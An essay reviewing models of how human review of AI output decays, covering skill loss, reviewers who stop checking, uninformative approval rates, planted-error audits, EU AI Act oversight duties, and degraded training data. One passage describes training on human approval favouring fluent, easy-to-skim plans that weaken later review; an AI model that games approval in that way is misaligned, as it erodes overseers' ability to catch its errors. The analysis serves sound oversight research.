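Steady-state loss would be hard to detect. In the example with α = 1, a firm would have to wait seven years for a loss that never exceeds 1.6%, and the AI would have changed many times by then. Output also rises at first whether adoption turns out well or badly. Firms would learn more by testing workers without AI before adoption and every six months afterwards, ideally after randomly assigning how much AI each worker uses. AI outages offer a rougher test of how workers perform without it.

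Firms could test whether people knowingly let their skills decline by looking at who uses AI most. If workers consider their future skill, those with portable skills and long careers ahead should use less AI than otherwise similar colleagues about to retire. If neither factor makes a difference, foresight probably has little effect on how much AI workers use. Caosun and Aral propose a test for managers that randomly assigns some to short-term bonuses and others to multi-year targets. Managers with short-term bonuses should push AI use higher and end up with less skilled workers, but only where adoption is close to causing a long-run loss.

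The two explanations of diverging skill also predict different patterns of behavior. According to Caosun and Aral, novices should use AI more than experts in jobs where skills are drifting apart. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, experts differ from novices by stepping in when the AI fails, which a firm could check by comparing records of who corrected which outputs. To test Ide's model, researchers would need to follow junior workers across employers and mentors, since the number of junior jobs could stay the same while the quality of training fell.

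So far, Caosun and Aral have checked only the short-run part of their model. They rated how much judgement various occupations require and compared the ratings with published experiments. The ratings correctly separated three studies in which AI helped weaker workers more from two in which it helped stronger workers more. The sample is small, and the comparison does not test whether skill later declined.

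## When review becomes a formality

Most published models of growing reliance on AI track how well people could do a task without it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), for example, describes a firm that decides how actively to involve a worker in a task the AI usually does better. Involving the worker lowers output today but preserves a skill the firm will need if the AI fails, gets a case outside its domain or goes offline. The model treats the worker as a substitute for the AI and leaves out how many of the AI's errors the worker would catch while the AI is running.

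Two other models come closer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's includes the catch rate but holds skill fixed. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* lets skill change and assumes that skilled people are better at recognising when the AI has failed, while a complete novice does no better than a coin toss. But recognising a failure takes no effort in that model, so nobody decides not to check. In real review, skill loss and skipped checks can reinforce each other. People who have lost skill gain less from each check, so they have less reason to check, and people who stop checking lose more skill.

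### Skill and effort in one example

A small example with invented numbers illustrates how this could work. It is not a published model.

A reviewer can approve an AI's output unread or check it first. A check takes effort worth c and catches an error with probability S, the reviewer's skill. If the AI's error rate is ε and a missed error costs L, a check saves εSL on average. A reviewer who considers only the output at hand will therefore check if:

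S > c / (εL)

Suppose c is $5 and L is $10,000:

| AI's error rate | Average loss from an unchecked output | Skill needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $20 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | $10 | 0.5 |
| 0.05% | $5 | 1 |

As the AI improves, the least skilled reviewers are the first to stop checking. When the error rate falls to 0.05%, even a perfect reviewer's check saves only $5 on average, which is what the check costs, so everyone stops reviewing.

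Now let skill change. People who check keep their skill, while people who don't check lose 10% of what remains each month. A fully skilled team starts with an AI that is wrong 0.2% of the time and checks everything. The AI's error rate then falls to 0.05% and the team stops. Later the rate goes back up to 0.2%, perhaps because the firm has given the AI harder work. Whether the team starts checking again depends on how long it has gone without:

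| Months without checking | Skill | Average saving from a check at a 0.2% error rate | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | $20.00 | 0.05% |
| 6 | 0.53 | $10.63 | 0.09% |
| 12 | 0.28 | $5.65 | 0.18% |
| 14 | 0.23 | $4.58 | 0.22% |
| 24 | 0.08 | $1.60 | 0.63% |
| 36 | 0.02 | $0.45 | 2.2% |

After 12 months, a check still saves more than $5, so the team resumes checking. After 14 months, it saves less than $5, so the team keeps approving everything unread. The AI is as unreliable as it was at the start, when the same people checked every output, but errors now cost an average of $20 per output. This hysteresis gets worse with time, because each further month raises the error rate needed for the team to resume checking.

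The 14-month figure depends on the decay rate. A loss of 10% a month roughly matches the meta-analysis of procedural skills, in which people lost half their accuracy gains from training after about 6.5 months. If reviewers lost skill as slowly as the Greek teachers did, at 4.3% a year, they could go more than 30 years without checking before they reached the same threshold.

Recovery may also be quick. Suppose a month of checking closes a tenth of the gap to full skill. If the employer makes the team check everything for one month after the 14-month break, skill rises to 0.31 and the team keeps checking voluntarily. After a three-year break, the employer would have to require three months of checking. The team is stuck only because its members compare the effort of checking today with what it saves today. Anyone who looked a few months ahead would accept a loss of 42 cents per output now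 to save $15 per output later.

### Changing the assumptions

The trap can disappear if some checks are quicker than others. Suppose the effort of a check is valued at between $0 and $10, spread evenly, and reviewers can tell in advance which outputs are quick to check. At an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer whose skill has fallen to 0.23 will check the 46% of outputs that take less than $4.58 of effort. If that much practice can sustain a skill of 0.46, their skill will rise, more outputs will become worth checking, and they will eventually recover fully. A tipping point requires behaviour that changes sharply over a narrow range of skill.

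False alarms make the trap worse. Suppose a reviewer with no skill wrongly rejects 2% of good outputs, each wrongful rejection wastes $500 of work, and the false-alarm rate falls in proportion as skill rises. A check by a half-skilled reviewer then costs $5 in effort and an average of $5 in wasted work. At an error rate of 0.2%, the skill needed to make checking worthwhile rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the team's skill falls below that level after seven months instead of 14.

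Review can also collapse while the AI stays the same, if reviewing does little to maintain reviewers' skill. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes that people learn much less from a task they do with AI than from one they do alone. Suppose constant checking sustains a skill of only 0.4, and each month reviewers' skill closes a tenth of the remaining gap to that level. The AI's error rate is 0.1%, and a team of former practitioners starts at full skill and checks everything. After about 17 months, the team's skill falls below 0.5, checking is no longer worth the effort, and the team stops. Until then, a manager would see the team checking everything and no change in the AI.

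Audits can keep people checking, but it depends on what they penalise. A fine for each missed error gives people less reason to check as the AI improves, for the same reason that paying for correct results does. If the employer instead asks reviewers to explain one output in 100, chosen at random, and fines them $250 if they haven't read it, skipping a check costs them $2.50 on average however rare errors are. This halves the skill reviewers need for checking to be worthwhile, at every error rate. With two audits in 100, everyone reads everything. If reviewing teaches little, though, people may read every word and still miss most of the errors. They would pass the audit because it only tests whether they have read the output.

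### The danger of an AI that is usually right

*Use It or Slowly Lose It* (2026), by James Siderius, Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor of the Tuck School of Business at Dartmouth, models effort and skill together. Shumsky and Taylor explain the model in the school's podcast episode *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*. A firm wants its workers to check the AI's output, but the workers do not bear the full consequences of errors. The problem arises when the AI is neither perfectly reliable nor predictably bad, because workers are then tempted to pass on its output unchecked, which sometimes causes harm. If the AI is perfectly reliable, their inattention does little harm, and if it is predictably bad, they stay alert because they know they have to.

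Within that middle range, a better AI can reduce the firm's profit because workers become more tempted to disengage and the firm has to spend more to keep them checking. Bastani and Cachon's contracting paradox, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, is similar, but Siderius and colleagues add the gradual loss of skill. According to *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, they find that the firm's most profitable arrangement may involve a long-term decline in skill.

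The invented example also has a danger zone. Suppose a reviewer's skill is 0.5. When the AI is wrong 0.12% of the time, the reviewer checks its work but misses half of the errors, and the missed errors cost an average of $6 per output. When the error rate falls to 0.09%, the reviewer stops checking and errors cost $9 per output. The error rate has to fall below 0.06% before losses are smaller than they were with review at 0.12%. In Siderius and colleagues' model, the firm can respond by paying for vigilance, but the example doesn't include that option.

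In the model, firms' choices depend on the task. Shumsky says that skill decays slowly in simple tasks and much faster in complex ones, and Taylor adds that effort can make up for missing expertise only when the task is simple. In call centres, where the work is simple and each case is worth little, firms may rely heavily on AI with minimal oversight. In health care, they have strong reasons to maintain expertise. Complex tasks often produce a sharp divide between workforces of mostly non-experts who rely on the AI and workforces of highly skilled experts who stay fully engaged. That looks like a pair of steady states, but Shumsky and Taylor do not say whether the same firm could end up in either one depending on where it started, as a tipping point would require, or whether the divide only reflects differences between firms.

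They also find that making a skill easier to relearn can reduce vigilance, because people expect to catch up later if they need to. Easier relearning makes a loss of skill less serious, but it also gives people less reason to avoid it.

Taylor also argues that better AI will not make the problem go away, because organisations will apply it to harder problems and there will always be tasks where it struggles. This would explain why an error rate might rise again after a long quiet period, as it does in the invented example. But this is a prediction about how organisations behave, and an organisation that kept the AI on the same task could see errors fall permanently.

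### Supervisors who never find out

The team in the example knew at once that the AI had got worse. Real reviewers may not, because what they learn about an AI depends on what they do with its output.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gürkan model a supervisor who repeatedly makes high-stakes decisions with a machine's advice, such as whether to order a biopsy. The supervisor learns whether the machine was right only if they act. Suppose the machine advises a biopsy for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 have cancer. Of the other 900, nine also have cancer. A doctor who always follows the advice will learn about the 40 false alarms but not the nine missed cancers. A doctor who overrules the machine and cancels a biopsy will not learn who was right about that patient either.

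Because the stakes are so high, the doctor chooses what is best for the current patient rather than ordering extra biopsies to test the machine. The doctor's beliefs about the machine therefore affect which cases provide evidence, and that evidence affects the doctor's later beliefs. De Véricourt and Gürkan prove that this process can fail in two ways. The doctor may hesitate forever, regularly overruling the machine without ever ignoring it completely, or may wrongly come to believe that the machine is better.

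The first failure leads the supervisor to keep overruling a machine that may deserve more trust, while the second could lead to rubber-stamping. The remedy depends on why the evidence is missing. In the 2022 version of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, the supervisor cannot observe whether the machine was right unless they act. The published version describes a *verification bias*, in which the supervisor does not verify the machine's advice unless they act. A hospital could reduce this bias by following up patients who did not have a biopsy and telling the doctor what happened to them.

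A reviewer who approves everything unread depends almost entirely on other people to find errors. The University of Queensland's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024) describes a company whose accountants had lost their skills after years of relying on rule-based software. The company learned this when a client found mistakes in reports that the team had prepared by hand. The accountants no longer knew enough to correct the mistakes, so the company had to pay the software's provider to do it.

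### Judging without doing

The invented example uses one number, S, for the ability to catch errors. Most of the evidence on skill loss concerns the ability to do the work, which may be a different skill. For example, someone who stops writing code may or may not become worse at judging it.

There is some evidence that skill at a task and the ability to catch AI errors in it go together. In the coding experiment described earlier, advanced programmers fixed far more of the silent errors than beginners did. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* cites a study by Allen and Choudhury in which workers with more experience in their field judged an algorithm's output more accurately. Managers and engineers interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described the same link. One said that employees who outsource their core thinking to AI lose the underlying ability and can no longer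 evaluate its output critically. Another described junior developers who accept AI suggestions without the experience to assess them. These accounts are plausible, but experienced people differ from beginners in more than practice, and the interviewees did not measure anybody's catch rate.

Many people also judge things they cannot make. *Can You Judge without Doing?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, gives as examples film critics who do not operate cameras and wine critics who could not produce the vintages they rate. It sets out two questions that decide whether a reviewer needs experience of doing the work. The first is whether everything that matters about quality is visible in the finished product. The second is whether people can learn what they need from others, or only by producing something themselves.

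If a product's quality is visible in the product itself, the paper suggests training evaluators through simulation. If quality also depends on how someone made the product, evaluators need documentation of the process. For instance, a laboratory report may read well even though its author left out inconvenient samples, and a reviewer would need the records to discover this. Where neither approach is feasible, the paper recommends a modest amount of production work to keep people's judgement calibrated. It predicts that judgement will decline in some kinds of work but not all. This prediction is reasonable, but it comes from a conceptual framework and still needs testing.

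Fahn and Li describe how Deloitte Australia agreed in October 2025 to refund part of its fee for a 237-page government report with apparent AI-generated errors, including citations to papers that do not exist. They attribute such failures to overloaded decision-makers who are tempted to rubber-stamp polished work. Lost skill would be an odd explanation here, because anyone can catch a fake citation by looking it up.

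Judging is also a skill that needs its own practice. A wine critic, for example, may never have made wine but has tasted a great deal of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites research by Rani and colleagues which found that, after prolonged use of AI tools to help detect misinformation, people detected significantly less of it when the tools were no longer available. Detecting misinformation does not require producing it, so these people had presumably stopped practising judgement itself.

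This makes the trap in the invented example harder to dismiss. It requires only that reviewers get worse at catching errors when they stop looking for them, not that they lose the ability to do the work. A company could keep its staff in practice at writing contracts and they could still become poor at reviewing them, although the writing would probably help.

### Why approval rates are uninformative

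Organisations often have records of how many AI outputs a reviewer approved and how many they overrode. These numbers are easy to collect, but they cannot show whether the review is nominal:

override rate = ε × (catch rate) + (1 − ε) × (false-alarm rate)

One known number on the left depends on three unknown numbers on the right. Here are four invented reviewers who each handle 10,000 outputs:

| Reviewer | Errors in the outputs | Outputs rejected | Errors caught |
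|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Rejects 1% at random | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks carefully, with a much better AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, but one catches 90% of the errors and the other 1%. The last two both approve nearly everything, although one of them does the job perfectly. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is ambiguous for the same reason. Setting a target rejection rate does not help, since a reviewer who must reject 1% of outputs can choose them at random.

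Reading times are slightly more informative. Someone who approves a 20-page contract in five seconds has not read it. But a long reading time proves little, because people can go through the motions of checking without paying attention. The operators in Bainbridge's plants could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

When errors are rare, a reviewer can have a clean record without reviewing well. At an error rate of 0.05%, a reviewer who handles 20 outputs a day will meet one error every 100 working days on average. They could read nothing and go months before an error gets past them, and longer before anybody notices it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the underlying problem *oversight saturation*. AI agents produce work faster than people can review it, and adding more agents multiplies that work. Approval becomes a reflex, and this can go on long before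 any specific failure gets through.

### How to measure the catch rate

To measure a reviewer's catch rate, someone has to know where the errors are. When the AI is good, natural errors are too rare to rely on. At an error rate of 0.1%, an organisation would have to recheck about 50,000 outputs thoroughly to find 50 errors. It can instead plant 50 errors among a few weeks of ordinary work. If a reviewer catches 45 of them, the true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. Far fewer planted errors are enough to show that review is only a formality. A reviewer who catches none of 20 probably has a catch rate below 14%.

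Planting errors both with and without warning can separate effort from skill. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of planted errors when warned of a test and 20% during ordinary work. If they check as well as they can during the test, and their ordinary checks are equally thorough, they check about a quarter of outputs in ordinary work. The team in the invented example would score 100% with a warning and 0% without one just after it stopped checking, and 23% and 0% after 14 months. Only the score with a warning would show that the team was losing its ability to catch errors.

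The planted errors have to resemble the real ones, including unfamiliar kinds. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* argues that people who rely on AI may perform acceptably under routine conditions while becoming less able to cope with harder or altered tasks. A test that repeats last year's errors could miss this decline. Taylor's advice to managers at the Tuck School of Business is to test whether people can still detect errors as well as checking the quality of the output, because while the AI is working well, the output will look good whether or not anyone could have caught a failure.

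The catch rate measures only part of what makes oversight effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so catching errors helps only if the reviewer can also act on them in time. They warn that a badly designed arrangement creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors but has nobody to report them to would fit that description.

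### Legal duties to oversee AI

Gaube and colleagues explain that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to mitigate risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the Act expects overseers to be able to monitor the system for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and overreliance, and interpret the output. It also expects them to be able to intervene and to disregard, override or reverse the output. Article 4 addresses training. According to *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, it requires those who deploy AI to consider people's knowledge, experience and education, and the context in which they will use the system.

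These duties address several of the causes of nominal oversight. Training should raise S, and the power to override an output gives people a reason to look for errors. The duties also name automation bias, the risk that overseers trust the system too much. But a person can have every ability on the list and still catch almost nothing if they have little reason to check. In the invented example, the fully skilled team still meets all of these requirements when it stops checking.

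A firm that wanted to do more than comply could measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch and act on the result. Gaube and colleagues' framework distinguishes the people who review individual outputs from those who monitor the system over days or weeks, and from compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. The monitors could plant the errors, and the compliance officers could ask to see the catch rates. Mitchell and colleagues would also have employers rotate reviewers to protect their attention, train them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skill in the underlying work. They argue that oversight currently falls almost entirely on users, who are told to double-check for mistakes but given few tools for doing so.

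More fundamentally, oversight mandates may require something people cannot do. Gaube and colleagues cite Green (2022) for the point that effective oversight is not humanly possible in some situations, and an earlier paper by Green and Chen as evidence that overseers can introduce errors and biases. Mitchell and colleagues, who also cite Green, observe that governance frameworks rarely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. If they can't, more training and stronger incentives will not produce real review. The organisation would have to slow the system down, restrict what it may do or make its work easier to inspect. If none of these is enough, human approval will not make the system safe to use.

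## When human work is also the AI's training data

In most of the models so far, an AI's capability does not depend on the people who use it. But developers train real AI systems partly on text and code that people wrote, on people's corrections, and on records of which outputs people approved. If reliance on AI weakens people's skill or attention, the next AI system may learn from worse material.

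Suppose an AI writes 1,000 reports, 100 of which are wrong, and its developer trains the next version on the reports that a reviewer approves. A reviewer who catches 80% of the wrong reports lets through 20, so about 2% of the training material is wrong. If the catch rate falls to 10%, about 9% is wrong, close to the 10% there would be without review.

An AI also goes out of date if nobody supplies new material. Donald Lange, a management professor at Arizona State University, argues that companies have to keep repairing their models as the world changes, and can do so only if they preserve human expertise (reported in Morrow, 2026, *The AI knowledge trap*).

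Training an AI on human approval can raise its approval rate without making its work more correct. Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired reviewers could make this worse. An alert reviewer may study an agent's plan and reject it, while a tired one approves the same plan because it reads fluently. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, and these will weaken the next round of review. This could happen without anyone intending it, but the effect has not been measured. Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing approvals against independent measures of how well people are reviewing. For example, a developer could ignore approvals from reviewers who miss planted errors.

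### Why delegated work adds little new data

*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which workers repeatedly aim at a moving target, such as the best strategy for a business. The closer they get, the better their output. A worker's skill, S, is the precision of their knowledge of the target, defined as 1 divided by the variance of their error. S is 13.5 for a beginner and settles at 29.6 for someone who always works without AI.

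Doing a task by hand gives the worker new information with precision h, which is 1 for a beginner and about 4.9 for a full expert. The AI draws instead on a shared record of what all workers did in the past, which has precision Q, and adds a little new information of its own. If the worker delegates a share D of the task:

precision of the work = S + (1 − D) × h + D × (Q + 0.08)

When AI first arrives, Q is 34.5. A beginner's work has a precision of 14.5 by hand and 48 with full delegation, so the temptation to delegate is strong. Learning follows a different rule:

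1 / (next year's S) = 0.895 / [S + h × (1 − 0.75D)] + 0.0078

The two constants reflect the target's movement, which makes old knowledge lose value. Q does not appear in this equation. The shared record improves today's work, but people learn only a quarter as much from a delegated task as from one they do themselves. Someone who always delegates ends up with a skill of 16.4.

The record stores workers' actions but not the knowledge behind them. When a beginner works by hand, about 7% of the action reflects new information, compared with 14% for an expert. When a beginner delegates, the share is about 0.2%, because the AI mostly repeats what the record already contains. An action's value as data rises with the square of this share, so an expert working by hand adds about four times as much as a beginner working by hand, and a beginner who delegates adds less than a thousandth of what they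 would have added by hand.

Each worker has good reason to ignore this, because delegating improves their own output now and one person's effect on a record shared by the whole economy is negligible. But when most people delegate, the record deteriorates for everyone. Economists call this kind of harm to others an *externality*.

Cai compares workers' own choices with those of an imaginary planner who sets each worker's AI use and takes the shared record into account. New workers arrive with a range of skills in one version of the model and all arrive as beginners in the other.

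| New workers | Who decides | Share delegated | Average skill | Data quality (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of skills | No AI available | 0 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| Range of skills | Workers | 0.73 | 20.3 | 22.6 |
| Range of skills | Planner | 0.40 | 23.8 | 28.8 |
| All beginners | No AI available | 0 | 25.4 | 34.5 |
| All beginners | Workers | 0.88 | 16.8 | 18 |
| All beginners | Planner | 0.39 | 21.7 | 27.4 |

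Once the economy has settled, the planner's choices raise average welfare in a given year by 5.9% in the first version and 12.3% in the second. The gains shrink to about 1.5% and 0.3% when the calculation includes the years of lower output while workers rebuild their skill.

The planner shrinks the low-skill trap but does not remove it. As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, there are two stable outcomes. When workers choose for themselves in the version with a range of skills, those who start above a skill level of about 25.5 rise to 29.6, and those who start below it fall to 16.4. Careers in the model last 30 years on average, which is too short for the least skilled workers to recover. The planner therefore lets them keep delegating everything and restricts AI use most for workers with slightly more skill, who can still learn quickly.

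Making the AI more efficient at using the record doesn't solve the problem either, because it still can't recover information that nobody recorded. If it becomes 20 times more efficient and all new workers are beginners, they delegate 99% of their work instead of 88%. The planner would have them delegate only 61%.

Even without a planner, the average worker's payoff in a given year is slightly higher than before AI, by 0.3% in one version and 1.1% in the other. But expected welfare over the rest of workers' careers is lower on average, by 6% and 13%, because more workers have low skill.

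The assumption that people learn only a quarter as much from work they delegate as from work they do themselves is weakly supported. Cai bases it partly on Bastani's chatbot trial, assuming that students who used the chatbot learned 83% as much in one month as those who didn't. Cai then raises 0.83 to the twelfth power, which gives 11% for a year. But someone who learns 83% as much each month also learns 83% as much over the year. Without this compounding, the three learning experiments that Cai uses give 83%, 84% and 49%. The right figure for full delegation could be lower, since the students may have done some of the work themselves.

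By Cai's account, the split into two skill groups has already faded when delegated work teaches 75% as much as doing the work oneself. The planner still improves welfare at that level, because delegated work adds little to the record however much people learn from it. Cai's argument about data is therefore more robust than the argument for the skill trap.

### When shared knowledge collapses but the AI does not

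Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) reach a bleaker result in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, even though their AI never gets worse. They take its accuracy as given and study what happens to human knowledge.

Good decisions in their model need two kinds of knowledge. A doctor has to understand how diseases work, which is general knowledge, and also what is happening to this particular patient. People who make an effort to understand their own case also add a little to general knowledge, which everyone shares. The AI supplies only the knowledge about the particular case. People then make less effort, and the shared stock, K, receives fewer contributions:

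1 / (next period's K) = 1 / (K + new contributions) + v

Here v is how much the world changes from one period to the next. If v is 0.1, people have to contribute 5 units each period just to keep K at 5.

A fall in K also weakens the incentive to learn, because details about a patient are of little use to a doctor who does not understand the disease. Whether knowledge collapses depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. Suppose K is already small, contributions are just enough to maintain it, and K then drops to a quarter of its level. The contributions needed to maintain it fall to about a sixteenth of what they were, and the reward for effort halves. If people cut their effort to an eighth, they still contribute more than enough and K recovers, but if they cut it to a thirty-second, K keeps falling towards zero.

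The threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. If the elasticity is higher, there is a tipping point, and a sufficiently accurate AI makes knowledge collapse from any starting level. If it is lower, a more accurate AI still reduces shared knowledge, but not to zero unless its accuracy grows without limit. An elasticity of 4 is very high, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect a lower one in professions such as medicine, where compulsory training guarantees a minimum of learning.

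In Cai's model, the AI gets worse as its data deteriorate, which gives people a reason to take some work back. People don't have this reason in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, because the AI's accuracy doesn't decline.

The model implies that society would be best off with a moderately accurate AI. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy of suspending AI agents while people rebuild shared knowledge, then permanently capping the agents' accuracy.

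That would be a drastic remedy, and it depends on an assumption that fits current AI poorly. In the basic model, the AI gives advice of varying accuracy about a particular patient but adds no general knowledge about disease, and the advice has no value without that knowledge. Real AI systems can explain diseases too. When Acemoglu and colleagues let the AI generate some general knowledge, the shared stock of that knowledge can still decline but never reaches zero. A less drastic remedy is to help people pool what they learn, for example through public forums and open repositories. In the model, this always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

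### Human feedback in a model of the web

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, follow an online archive such as Wikipedia. Their model tracks the archive's size and quality, the skill of an AI that learns from it, human skill, and the number of questions people ask the AI. The AI also learns from its users' feedback:

improvement from feedback = rate × [questions / (questions + constant)] × (highest possible A − A)

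This formula doesn't include human skill, so the AI learns as much from the feedback of people who have forgotten a subject as from the feedback of experts. It even learns faster when the public is less skilled, because people who know less ask more questions.

One of the paper's more hopeful simulations relies on this assumption. With a feedback rate of 0.50 instead of 0.03, the AI keeps improving while mediocre AI text fills the archive and human skill stalls. Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that strong human feedback can prevent *model collapse*, the decline in quality when models learn from earlier models' output. But this conclusion holds only under the model's assumption that people's feedback stays good even when their skill does not.

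The paper also recommends strict checks on what enters the archive. In its worst scenario, a large amount of AI text enters and everything declines, while in a similar scenario with a stricter entry standard the system stays stable. But the second scenario also has five times the human contribution rate and a lower AI contribution rate, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the difference.

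Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted the archive-growth part of their model to Wikipedia before and after the release of ChatGPT. The estimated contribution per active editor fell from 0.70 to 0.22, and the AI coefficient rose from almost zero to 0.96. The fit cannot show that AI contributions rose, because they had no data on which pages AI had written and used Wikipedia page views to stand in for questions to AI.

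There is more direct evidence that people are publishing less of what they learn. Cai cites research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that weekly contributions to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% after ChatGPT's release. But a drop in the number of contributions doesn't show whether the remaining contributors have become less skilled.

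### AI suggestions change human labels

Human labels can become less independent even when people look at every item. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled quotes from community conversations. In the main part, the quotes came from New York discussions about health and vaccines. Five people read each quote and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

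Without suggestions, a majority of the five applied about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, they applied between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The number of quotes given one label, for people who based their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. People who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the human labels as an answer key for GPT-4 and measured its performance with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed labels and wrongly applied ones. The same model scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A developer who relied on the assisted labels would therefore rate the model much higher than one who used the unaided labels.

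Adding reviewers does not correct mistakes that they all share. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time. But if they all accept the same wrong AI suggestion, the vote is wrong. Shared mistakes can therefore damage training data more than a modest loss of individual skill does.

The experiment has limits. The task was subjective, so some suggestions may have pointed people to labels they had overlooked. Specialists might have resisted the suggestions more than online workers did, and the AI models are now old. Schroeder and colleagues also did not train a model on the altered labels, so they showed that AI can shift the labels people choose, but not that this shift makes the next AI worse.

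### Raters who improved with experience

Human judgement does not have to decline when people spend their time checking AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual raters working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first wave and 82.7% in a later wave drawn from the same pool.

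This was not a controlled test of practice. People could join or skip each wave, so weaker raters may have dropped out. Between waves, some had practised with AI help and some had done fact-checking for other teams. The result is still evidence against inevitable decline, because checking AI output can itself be practice.

An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the average rater even in the later wave. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the later raters. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.7%, so human judgement was still a useful signal.

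The type of help the AI gave also mattered. In the middle wave, showing raters only search results and quotations from sources raised their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 67.3% to 73.3%. By the last wave, this no longer helped. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence as well lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who wants independent human feedback would be safer asking for people's judgement before showing them the AI's.

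### Tasks where AI needs less human feedback

AI may come to depend less on human signals. Developers can reward a model automatically when a computer can check its answers, and they can use one AI to rate another. If that works, people's skills could fade without making the AI any worse.

Cai accepts this for tasks where the reward is both clear and frequent, such as games, formal mathematics and protein-structure prediction. In formal mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can learn from its own attempts even if few people could judge them.

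Programming fits only in part, because tests give quick feedback but reward any code that passes them. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, billing code that ignored refunds passed the supplied checks, so training on those checks alone would have rewarded the error. Someone has to know that refunds matter and write a test for them.

In some professional work, the outcome eventually shows whether a judgement was correct. A biopsy, for example, can show whether a doctor or an AI read a scan correctly. Such results can keep an AI's training data up to date even if doctors delegate heavily, provided that hospitals follow up the patients. Outcomes help least in legal analysis, business strategy and many clinical judgements, where feedback comes late, depends partly on opinion and has several dimensions. Cai expects the data problem to be most serious in these areas.

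AI feedback can cover those tasks too, but it still depends on earlier human judgement. Trained people wrote the demonstrations that Google's fact-checker learned from, and other trained people supplied the answers used to grade it. Jain and colleagues expect that people will still be needed to write the rules that AI raters apply and to test the raters. They also argue that AI cannot work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

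AI raters may share the mistakes of the models they rate. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's labels matched those of Meta's Llama model (F1 score of 0.62) more closely than those of unaided people (0.47). Two AI systems can agree because they are both right or because they misread the text in the same way. Mitchell and colleagues add that as developers move to AI feedback, they become less able to rely on human feedback to correct a model.

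However, developers may not need most users to stay skilled. The workers in Cai's model receive nothing for the data they create, but a developer can pay a small group of specialists to write demonstrations and label difficult cases. This resembles the planner's solution, which in effect pays people for adding new information. A few hundred well-practised experts might keep an AI accurate while millions of its users forget how to do the work. Most of the people responsible for checking the AI's output would then still be losing the skill to do so.

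## Required practice without AI as insurance

An employer can slow the loss of skill by making people do part of their work without AI. If the AI is better than they are, this lowers output every week and helps only when the AI fails or someone has to catch its mistakes. Required practice therefore resembles insurance, with the lost output as the premium.

### The break-even condition

Suppose staff do a share m of their work without AI, which keeps their skill at S. V is the value of a year of perfect work, p is the chance of a serious AI failure in a given year, and L is what that failure would cost if nobody could step in. If skill falls to zero without practice, and a person with skill S prevents a share S of the loss, practice pays when:

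p × L × S > m × (A − S) × V

The left side is the loss that practice prevents in an average year, and the right side is the premium.

Take a team with V = $1 million and A = 0.9 that does 20% of its tasks without AI, so that D = 0.8. The formula from Huang and Vishnoi for skill at a fixed level of delegation, (1 − D) / (1 − D + ΔD), then gives S for different values of Δ, the strength of decay relative to learning:

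| Δ | Long-run skill with 20% practice | Yearly premium | Average yearly loss (p × L) above which practice pays | Practice needed to keep skill at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | $37,000 | $52,000 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | $113,000 | $340,000 | 54% |
| 1 | 0.20 | $140,000 | $700,000 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.11 | $158,000 | $1,420,000 | 82% |

If a failure with nobody able to step in would cost $5 million, required practice is worth its cost at Δ = 0.1 even if such failures happen only about once a century. At Δ = 2, they would have to happen at least every three and a half years. Huang and Vishnoi use Δ = 2 as an illustration, not an estimate from data, so an employer cannot rely on either threshold.

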